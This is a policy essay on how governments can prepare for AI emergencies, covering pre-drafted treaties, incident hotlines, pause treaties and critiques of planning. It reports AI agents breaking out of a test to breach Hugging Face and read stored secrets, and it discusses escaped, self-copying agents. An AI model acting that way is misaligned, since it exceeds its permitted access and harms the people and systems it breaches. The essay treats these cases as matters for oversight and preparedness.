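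Summit declarations have been fairly good at building expertise, which is a reason to keep holding summits. But they have been poor at creating obligations between states, so an emergency planner has reason to leave them out of any list of guaranteed help.

### Drafting agreements before a crisis

Governments often agree to things in a crisis that they would have rejected a month earlier. In March 2026 Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, argued that they should therefore draft international agreements on AI before a crisis. It drew on the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19, which support the argument to different degrees.

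When the 2008 financial crisis came, governments already had institutions they could use to respond. Finance ministers from the G20 countries had been meeting since 1999, so when the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, their leaders could use the same group and met within two months. The US central bank had begun lending dollars to the European and Swiss central banks in December 2007, and by the end of October 2008 it had extended these arrangements to 14 central banks. Officials could copy a working agreement, which was much faster than designing a new one while banks were failing.

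WannaCry was a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. In May 2017 it spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had published a fix two months earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it. A security researcher stopped most of the spread within hours by registering a web address that the program checked before running. This was partly luck and involved no international agreement. The next month, despite the attack, a group of government experts at the UN failed to agree on how international law applies to cyberattacks, a question governments had disputed for years.

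COVID-19 shows that an agreement may not be enough. Binding health regulations already required countries to notify the World Health Organization of a potential international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. The organisation declared an emergency on 30 January 2020, but many governments did little for weeks and then competed for masks and vaccines. Countries took more than three years to negotiate a new pandemic agreement, which they adopted in May 2025.

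A draft helps most when countries broadly agree on an aim but lack a way to achieve it, as central banks did in 2008. It can't replace domestic preparation, because a warning is of little use to a government that has no masks, backups or plan.

Drafting early is also risky, because a text that officials wrote for one kind of emergency may be wrong for the next, and frightened leaders might adopt it without reading it closely. It would be sensible to draft the procedures in detail, such as who calls whom, and leave more of the substance to be decided during the emergency.

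### An emergency channel between countries

During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader. The following June, the two countries agreed to set up a direct line. They remained enemies and didn't have to trust each other to use it.

Nuclear accidents provide a closer model for AI. The Soviet Union did not publicly acknowledge the April 1986 explosion at Chernobyl until two days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Five months later, countries adopted a treaty that requires them to promptly notify any country that a nuclear accident could affect. It came into force that October, which shows that governments can quickly bring even a binding agreement into force if it is narrow and they are frightened enough.

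Such a duty is even more necessary for AI in one respect. Radiation sets off detectors in other countries, but an AI agent that has copied a database may leave no obvious trace. The country under attack may depend entirely on the developer's home government for a warning.

A short agreement on AI emergencies might contain these terms:

- Each country names an office that answers at any hour, and tests the line every month.
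- A host state, meaning one with legal authority over the developer or its computers, warns affected countries within 24 hours of learning that a model has entered their systems, even if nobody has been hurt.
- The first message describes what to look for and whether the system is still running. The cause can follow later.
- A country under attack can ask the host state to halt a particular workload. The host state must reply within two hours and give a reason if it refuses.
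- The countries rehearse together once a year and publish how long each step took.

Such an agreement would have given Australia a warning in June 2026 only if the US government had known about the breach. No federal law requires AI companies to report incidents, so the host state would first have to require them to. It would also need a clear legal power to halt a workload, or it could do little more than pass the request on to the company.

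Governments would hesitate over some of these terms because a warning reveals a weakness that another country's spies could use, and a request to halt a workload could be a trick to slow down a competitor. Leaving the final decision with the host state solves much of the second problem but weakens the agreement. Even so, getting a refusal with a reason within two hours would be far better than hearing nothing for three months.

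Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed when asked that her government should have a "kill switch" for foreign models in an emergency, and said that the ability to cut off a model "has to be a condition of the sale", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). A buyer could get this through an ordinary contract, without a treaty. It would protect Barbados from a faulty service it had bought, but it would not stop an agent in another country's data centre from attacking a Barbadian bank, so it can't replace an arrangement with the host state.

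### The UN call for a framework within a year

Mottley was speaking at an AI safety summit that her government and the UN hosted in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. At its close, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a multilateral framework within a year for managing AI risks and to put independent oversight in place, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

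The framework Guterres wants would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. He also wants countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses. These measures would fill several gaps in the summit declarations, but the published outline contains no capability thresholds and doesn't specify who could order a company to halt a system.

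The UN has an advantage over summits that invite a few dozen governments because it includes many more countries. According to allAfrica, 111 countries joined a discussion on governing AI for the first time at the UN's dialogue in July. Those countries would also suffer from an AI emergency, and they have little other influence over AI companies.

A year is very little time for nearly 200 countries to agree on anything detailed, but it may still be too long given how fast AI is improving. If the length of hacking tasks that AI can handle keeps doubling every 4.7 months, as the UK institute estimated in February, it will grow almost sixfold during the negotiations. The countries could start with a notification agreement, which depends less on what the newest model can do, and add testing rules later. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to persuade governments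 to finish.

The greater difficulty is getting the United States and China to accept oversight. In September, Guterres warned about AI just after President Trump had played down the risk, as CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026) reported. A framework that included neither country would cover very few of the leading developers. It could still work through market access, which Macron told the Bridgetown summit should depend on accepting the Paris Call's principles. But signatories would then have to keep popular products out of their markets.

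The UK is trying another route and wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 is much smaller than the UN and includes the United States and China, but nearly all the countries that only recently joined the discussion would be left out.

### Treaties to slow development

Some people think better warnings and faster responses will not be enough, because nobody could reliably contain a superintelligent system. They want governments to agree to slow down before anyone builds one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. In November 2025, its researchers published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

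The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and supervised those above 10²². That limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's, so companies would have to stop training new frontier models. People could keep using existing AI.

Verification would rely mostly on chips, which are easier to count than ideas. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be at a registered site, where inspectors could check its use. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If 16 of them ran at 40% of that speed, they would need

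10²⁴ / (16 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about five years, to reach the banned level. One hidden group of that size is not much of a threat. A hundred of them working together perfectly could do it in 18 days, although coordinating them over the internet would slow them down. Inspectors would therefore need to find most of the chips that companies have already sold, as well as track new ones.

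Better training methods cause a harder problem. If they keep making each operation three times as useful every year, as they recently have, then three years from now 10²⁴ operations will achieve as much as 2.7 × 10²⁵ do now. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict the research itself. The draft restricts research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. This would be hard to enforce, because a few researchers with a new idea don't need a large building that satellites could photograph, and inspectors could hardly question all of them. The institute's researchers think their plan would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it at once, but acknowledge that progress in AI could make it less effective.

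A country must also want to keep its promise. Suppose that cheating brings a gain of G if nobody notices and a loss of S if somebody does, and that inspectors catch a cheat with probability d. Cheating pays when

(1 − d) × G > d × S.

If a government would gain as much from cheating undetected as it would lose from being caught, inspectors need to catch more than half of all cheats to deter it. If the gain is nine times the loss, they need to catch more than 90%. A government that expects the first superintelligence to bring lasting military dominance will consider the gain very large, and there might be no realistic inspection that would deter it. But if it expects the system to escape and kill its makers, it has no reason to cheat, even without inspections.

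That disagreement matters more than any detail of the draft, and it also exists within the industry. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for slower development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to proceed at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). *AI 2040: Plan A*, another proposal to slow development, faces the same two problems, because any joint slowdown requires rivals to check on each other and to keep believing that it is worthwhile.

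Some people who take the danger seriously also object to a pause. It would delay new medicines and other benefits, and inspectors with access to every large data centre would have a lot of power. If the pause collapsed after several years, companies might rush to use all the chips and ideas that had built up. Supporters can reply that those years would allow time for safety research, and that delayed benefits are better than an irreversible disaster.

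The draft concedes that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. Some of the work toward one would be useful even if that never changes. For example, a register of large chip clusters would help a government find the machines running an escaped agent. Governments could also test ways of checking what the clusters are being used for before agreeing to any limits.

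## Whether governments can plan for this at all

These preparations, from incident reports to treaties, are worth making only if governments can plan usefully for a technology that often surprises the people who build it. Some critics think preparing is hopeless. Others think it is unnecessary because AI will spread slowly, or dangerous because a country that prepares will hold itself back.

### Preparing for surprises

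A government may prepare carefully for one emergency and face a different one. After the US warning about encryption in December 2026, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #197* that AI will gain abilities in ways people were not considering, and that anyone with a fixed list of what it will do is "reasoning from a bad premise".

Expectations about the pace of progress are just as unstable. Early in 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected it by 2030 and thought 2027 was plausible. Less than two months earlier, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) had made the sceptical case. A minister who read both would have little idea which year to plan for.

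The encryption case also shows that planning can help even when governments expect the wrong threat. US officials had prepared for quantum computers rather than AI, but the remedy was the same, so an agency that had already listed its vulnerable systems was better off.

Cheap measures don't need precise forecasts either. Suppose that drafting and rehearsing a power to halt a workload costs $20 million and would cut the losses from a $100 billion disaster by 1%, or $1 billion. It is worth the money if the chance of that disaster is above 2%, so someone who puts the chance at 5% and someone who puts it at 50% can both support it. If the same benefit cost $500 million, the chance would have to be above 50%, and the decision would depend much more on whose forecast was right. Uncertainty is therefore a good reason to avoid expensive measures that help in only one future, but governments can still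 justify cheap ones.

### Slow laws and scarce experts

The dates of recent measures show how far governments can lag behind new models.

| Measure | Started | Took effect | Time taken | Some models released in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models, with fines | Proposal of the AI Act, April 2021 | August 2026 | 64 months | GPT-4, o3, GPT-5.5 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signature, December 2025 | January 2027 | About 12 months | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra |
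| First deadlines under the White House accord | Signature, September 2026 | 31 December 2026 | 3 months | Four Gemini 4 models, GPT-6.2 Astra |
| US officials' meeting with bank chiefs about Claude Mythos | Announcement of the model, early April 2026 | By 14 April 2026 | About a week | – |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers had to add them during the negotiations.

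The last row shows that governments can act quickly. In early April, Anthropic announced that Mythos was too powerful to release to the public, according to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos Moment*. Within days, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called the heads of the largest American banks to an emergency meeting (ThePrint's *AI model Claude Mythos has alarmed the US* (2026)). By 23 April, India was telling its banks to prepare for AI-driven cyber threats, although nobody had attacked them (OECD's *Indian Government Urges Banks to Prepare for AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026)). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also briefed the US cybersecurity agency and CAISI.

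Holding a meeting is much easier than passing a law, and it doesn't repair a bank's software. But a government can pass a law in advance that names an official, sets out the official's power and its limits, and lets the official update the technical tests within days. This gives parliament less control over the details, so it works best for narrow powers that expire.

Governments can fix a lack of expertise more easily than the problem of speed. The UK's AI Security Institute is only about three years old, and it has already run the hacking tests described earlier. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) identifies two obstacles that governments could remove. British and American civil servants in sensitive jobs could not easily use the best publicly available models, and rigid hiring procedures often reject skilled applicants who lack formal qualifications.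 Governments with more experts would still face some surprises, since the institute expected its hardest test network to withstand attack for much longer than it did.

### Companies' reasons to resist

A plan that relies on companies to disclose problems with their models may fail when disclosure would cost them the most. According to Salvaggio, Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it prepared to sell shares in November. If bad news about a model reduced that valuation by 1%, shareholders would lose $14 billion, which is 14,000 times California's maximum fine of $1 million for a violation.

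Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told NPR that slowing AI is a "collective action problem" (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, 2026, *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'*). Every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but a company that slows down alone loses customers while its rivals still build the same dangerous model.

One reason for governments to get involved is that a company can more easily accept a limit that also binds its competitors. Companies aren't always the ones resisting such limits. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for a slowdown across the leading companies, and President Trump rejected calls for more oversight (PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026)).

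The administration has since become firmer about incidents. In October its Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report them and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, says the group relies on current law, and no current federal law requires those reports.

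Secrecy damages a plan more for some dangers than for others. If an AI agent attacks a hospital, the hospital will notice something and the cloud company will have records, so officials can find out from them. But if a company's models are speeding up its research tenfold, almost all the evidence is inside the company. Whistleblowers could help, but a government should assume it will learn of that danger late.

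### Acting too early or too late

In the 1900s a British royal commission on motor cars thought the cars' worst problem was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. The sociologist David Collingridge used this example in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). The commissioners could have shaped the car fairly easily, but they couldn't foresee what it would do to cities. By the time people understood that, they had built suburbs that depended on driving. The Collingridge dilemma, as it is now called, is that a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows what needs controlling.

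The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar "evidence dilemma" between acting on weak evidence and waiting until it is too late, but the cause is different. Collingridge worried that society would come to depend on a technology. The report's concern is that AI abilities may advance faster than researchers can study them, so a model could do great harm before anyone depends on it.

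The two problems call for different remedies. Collingridge recommended decisions whose mistakes are quick to detect and easy to correct. For example, a hospital that adopts an AI system could keep its paper procedures, and a ministry could insist on a contract that lets it change suppliers. These steps do little about speed, which calls for early test results and actions the government has already tied to thresholds.

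Neither remedy helps much with decisions that nobody can reverse. If a company delays publishing a model's weights for three months and the model proves harmless, the public loses three months of use, whereas nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are published. It therefore makes sense to demand less evidence for a short delay than for a permanent ban. Laws can be hard to reverse too, so rules that rest on thin evidence should have an expiry date.

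Even a government that follows all this advice will sometimes act on evidence that later looks weak, and it can only try to keep those mistakes small.

### Plans that only reassure

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for disasters that organisations had little idea how to handle, such as nuclear war and huge oil spills. He called them "fantasy documents". The plans did more to convince the public that someone was in control than to guide a response, though the planners were not necessarily lying.

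One of his cases was the plan of Alyeska, the company responsible for responding to oil spills in Alaska's Prince William Sound. The company had planned for a spill of 200,000 barrels and promised to have equipment at the site within about five hours. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled roughly 260,000 barrels. Alyeska's response barge was awaiting repairs and reached the ship more than ten hours after the accident.

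Clarke's cases suggest several signs of a fantasy document, and ways to check an AI plan for each.

| Sign | In Alaska | A check for an AI plan |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has ever done what the plan promises | Nobody had recovered most of the oil from such a large spill at sea | Ask when a cloud company last halted a real workload on request, and how long it took |
| The authors borrow confidence from an easier problem | Crews had dealt with small spills | Ask which steps would fail if the system copied itself |
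| The equipment or staff exist mainly on paper | The barge was out of service | Phone the duty officer on a Sunday |
| The authors wrote it for outsiders | The company needed a plan to satisfy regulators | Ask the people named in it what they would do first |

A fantasy document can be worse than no plan, because it may lead people to accept a risk they would otherwise have refused. For example, an AI company might point to its emergency plan when it asks to train a more dangerous model, and officials who have never tested the plan might agree.

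Clarke's criticism is strong against plans that nobody has tested, but much weaker against plans that officials rehearse and correct, especially if they publish what went wrong. After the Medicare breach, Australia's government published its own review, which concluded that its cyber procedures were not designed for such an incident. Officials writing only to reassure would probably have left out such an embarrassing conclusion.

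### Harm from the plan itself

Planning can also lead to needless rules. David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", warns that overregulation could make the United States lose its lead over China, which he puts at six to nine months (Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). A rule that stopped all training for two months would use up between a fifth and a third of that lead. But a 72-hour halt in an emergency would use up less than 2%, and repairing a hospital's software would use up none of it.

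Rules can protect large companies from competition. If complying with a safety law costs $5 million a year, that is 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 10% for one that earns $50 million. Lawmakers can exempt small developers, as California does from some of its duties, though a small company could still build a dangerous model. Emergency measures can also protect large companies. Anthropic gave a consortium of large technology companies and banks access to Mythos, and IDSA's *The Making of a Mythos* finds the logic defensible but is concerned about who gets access.

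The danger of excessive state power is harder to remove. Officials who can decide which companies may use a powerful model could favour the president's friends. Court review and short time limits would make this less likely, but a government that wants to abuse a power may also ignore the limits on it.

### Whether coming second is the greater risk

Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, argues that not being first is the greater risk. In June the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, likewise said that America's "biggest risk" on AI is China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

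The encryption case supports them. American companies found the weaknesses first and warned their government, which had time to warn everyone else. Mowshowitz, who takes the dangers of AI very seriously, also thinks some new abilities could have terrifying consequences if American companies did not have a large lead.

However, being first doesn't protect a country from its own models. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another American company, and a larger lead over China would not have stopped them. Thieves can also wipe out a lead by copying a model.

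How much risk a country should accept to stay ahead depends on how bad it would be to lose. Suppose that a careful country has a 60% chance of being first, and a 5% chance of disaster if it is. By racing, it raises those figures to 80% and 15%. Let b be the chance of disaster if its rival gets there first. Racing is safer only if

0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × b < 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × b,

which simplifies to b > 45%. The numbers are invented, but they show where the disagreement lies. Someone who thinks that a Chinese lead would almost certainly be disastrous will want to race, and someone who puts the chance at 20% will not.

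Clayton's argument is therefore a serious objection to a unilateral pause, but hardly one to preparation. MacAskill and Moorhouse even see a strong lead as useful for safety, because the leading country could slow down during the most dangerous period without being overtaken. A country gets that benefit only if it plans to slow down.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that most talk of AI emergencies starts from a mistaken picture of AI as something like a separate species that may become superintelligent. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they call AI normal in the way that electricity and the internet are, so the word does not mean unimportant.

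The spread of a technology can be divided into three stages, which a review in Jotwell illustrates with legal software. Creating a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool with it is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Diffusion is usually slow because people have to change how they work. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but it took until around 1920 for electricity to supply about half the power in American factories, partly because owners had to redesign their buildings to benefit from it.

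If AI spreads slowly, society will have time to adapt, and governments should concentrate on resilience and on reducing uncertainty. *AI as Normal Technology* opposes nonproliferation, which means trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands. A country that relies on this becomes vulnerable as soon as one model leaks, and the few who have the models gain a great deal of power.

Some of what happened in 2026 fits this view well. AI proved famous theorems, yet forecasters who expected no large effects on employment or GDP were right. Narayanan and Kapoor warned in September 2025 that people who adopted their view because GPT-5 was disappointing might have misunderstood that view. It is mainly about what happens after a technology is invented, so impressive new models don't refute it either.

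The break-ins fit the slow-diffusion argument less well. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test, before any customer had used the main model involved, so the harm came before diffusion had begun. Slow diffusion can also leave defenders behind attackers, because criminals can attack while a hospital waits for its purchasing committee to approve replacing an old scanner.

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that better isolation might have prevented the attack without any theory of superintelligence. In their essay, they favour ordinary controls such as monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving each system only the access it needs, and OpenAI had failed at several of these.

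oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it isn't evidence against the essay. A more useful observation comes from Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, who notes that predictions of imminent superintelligence combine a view about where AI is heading with a view about speed and scale. A planner can accept the first and remain unsure about the second. Resilience would still deserve most of the money, since it helps at any speed, but a government would also want a cheap and tested way to halt an escaped agent.

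### The case for prohibition

ControlAI takes nearly the opposite view. It thinks companies may soon build superintelligence, that nobody could control it, and that governments should prohibit its development. Its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, proposed preventing superintelligence for 20 years.

Emergency managers assume that people will survive a disaster, recover and learn from it. If a system can outthink everyone trying to contain it, people may not be able to recover from the first failure. Officials can't rehearse realistically against such a system, because they would have to invent its moves and it would come up with better ones. On this view, a response plan for superintelligence is a fantasy document in Clarke's sense, and may do harm by making further development seem acceptable.

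This argument is convincing if the danger is a system that nobody can stop, because then only prevention helps and faster responses do not. But it depends on such a system being possible and reasonably near, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny. People could also survive and learn from most of the emergencies of 2026, and a ban on superintelligence would not have repaired the water plants.

Even a ban on advanced AI would require much of the same preparation. Governments would have to define what they were banning, find the computers, test models for forbidden abilities and stop anyone who broke the rules. A state that can't yet halt a single AI workload couldn't enforce a ban next year. Supporters and opponents of a ban therefore both have reason to build these state capabilities, although they disagree about how to use them.

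### Leaving hard problems to AI advisers

Some people who expect superintelligence think most other planning is pointless. They argue that if the system turns out to be hostile, no other plan will matter, and if it does what people want, it can solve the remaining problems better than today's officials could.

MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote their paper partly to answer this. They expect AI that can do research to compress decades of change into a few years, and part of their case rests on a standard growth model. In the long run, technology improves at a yearly rate of

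g = λ × n / β,

where n is the growth in research effort, λ reflects researchers duplicating one another's work, and β reflects good ideas getting harder to find. With λ = 0.75, β = 2.4 and effort growing by 4% a year, technology improves by 1.25% a year. To get a century of progress in a decade, research effort would have to rise more than 600-fold. Their conservative scenario has it rising ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches the research effort of people.

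MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that physical experiments and drug trials would slow this down, but they still think a century's worth of change in a decade is more likely than not. If they are right, a law that took three years to pass would arrive after 30 years' worth of change. The forecast could be far too high, since the model extrapolates well beyond its data. Their advice on what can wait would be useful even if change were slower.

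| Problem | Can it wait for better AI? | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching by hand for new drugs | Mostly | AI may soon outdo the early work |
| Nanotechnology | Mostly | It will probably come late |
| AI that persuades or misleads the public | No | It may come before AI that can help to govern it |
| A leader who uses AI to seize power | No | Weaker AI may be enough, and the winner would control the later adviser |
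| Rules for autonomous weapons and outer space | No | Countries are setting them now, and the last major space agreement has lasted nearly 60 years |
| A promise by the US and China to share the benefits | No | The winner will have no reason to agree afterwards |

The last row holds only if neither country knows who will win. Suppose a country values its share of the world's resources at the square root of that share, so each extra slice matters less. A guaranteed 20% is then worth √0.2 ≈ 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything is worth only 0.2. A country with that chance of winning should take the guaranteed 20%. Once it has won, it has everything and would only lose by sharing.

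Even excellent advice from an AI system helps only if officials can and will use it. Politicians already choose many of their human advisers for loyalty, and might choose an AI system that flatters them. Electing and training officials also takes years, so some of the people who will have to judge the advice are already in their jobs. Another problem is that if a model escapes, the best available adviser may be a copy of that model.

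Deferring some work is still sensible. A government needn't write detailed rules for nanotechnology now, though it could hire a few experts in case the field advances sooner than expected. But it can't leave the power to halt a workload, or limits on its own use of AI, to a system that doesn't exist yet.

### Four different claims about planning

Much of the argument over whether planning works fails to distinguish between four claims: that a plan can predict events, prevent harm, shorten delay or improve decisions. Hurricane Katrina shows that some of these claims can be true of a plan when others are false.

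In July 2004, officials rehearsed their response to "Hurricane Pam", an invented storm that flooded New Orleans and forced a million people to leave. Katrina flooded the city 13 months later, and well over a thousand people died. The exercise had predicted the disaster very well, but it did not prevent the harm because the levees were no stronger and officials had not finished the plans it called for.

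Louisiana's traffic plan saved time before Hurricane Katrina. The state had redesigned it after a chaotic evacuation in September 2004, and more than a million people got out, partly by using both sides of the highways. New Orleans handled the decision to evacuate less well. The mayor ordered everyone to leave less than a day before the storm arrived, after asking lawyers whether the city might be liable for closing hotels.

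For AI, prediction is the weakest of the four claims, and a good plan doesn't depend on it. Prevention is plausible where a government can repair something specific, such as a flaw in hospital software, but prevention is hard to prove because nobody sees the attacks that would have succeeded without the repair.

A shorter delay is much easier to measure. If agents read OpenAI's 956 secrets at a steady rate during the five and a half hours it took to stop the July tests, stopping them in one hour would have limited the number read to about 174. A government can time such halts in advance and see whether they get faster.

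Showing that a plan improves decisions is harder, because how a decision turns out depends partly on luck. Peter Huang, who doubted that anyone could write a comprehensive plan, still told the Institute for Security and Technology that its exercise was a valuable starting point for thinking about future crises. Participants often say this about exercises. Organisers could test whether a plan helps by giving it to half of the teams and having judges mark every team's decisions without knowing which teams had it. With ten teams the result would only be suggestive, but it would be better evidence than the participants' opinions.
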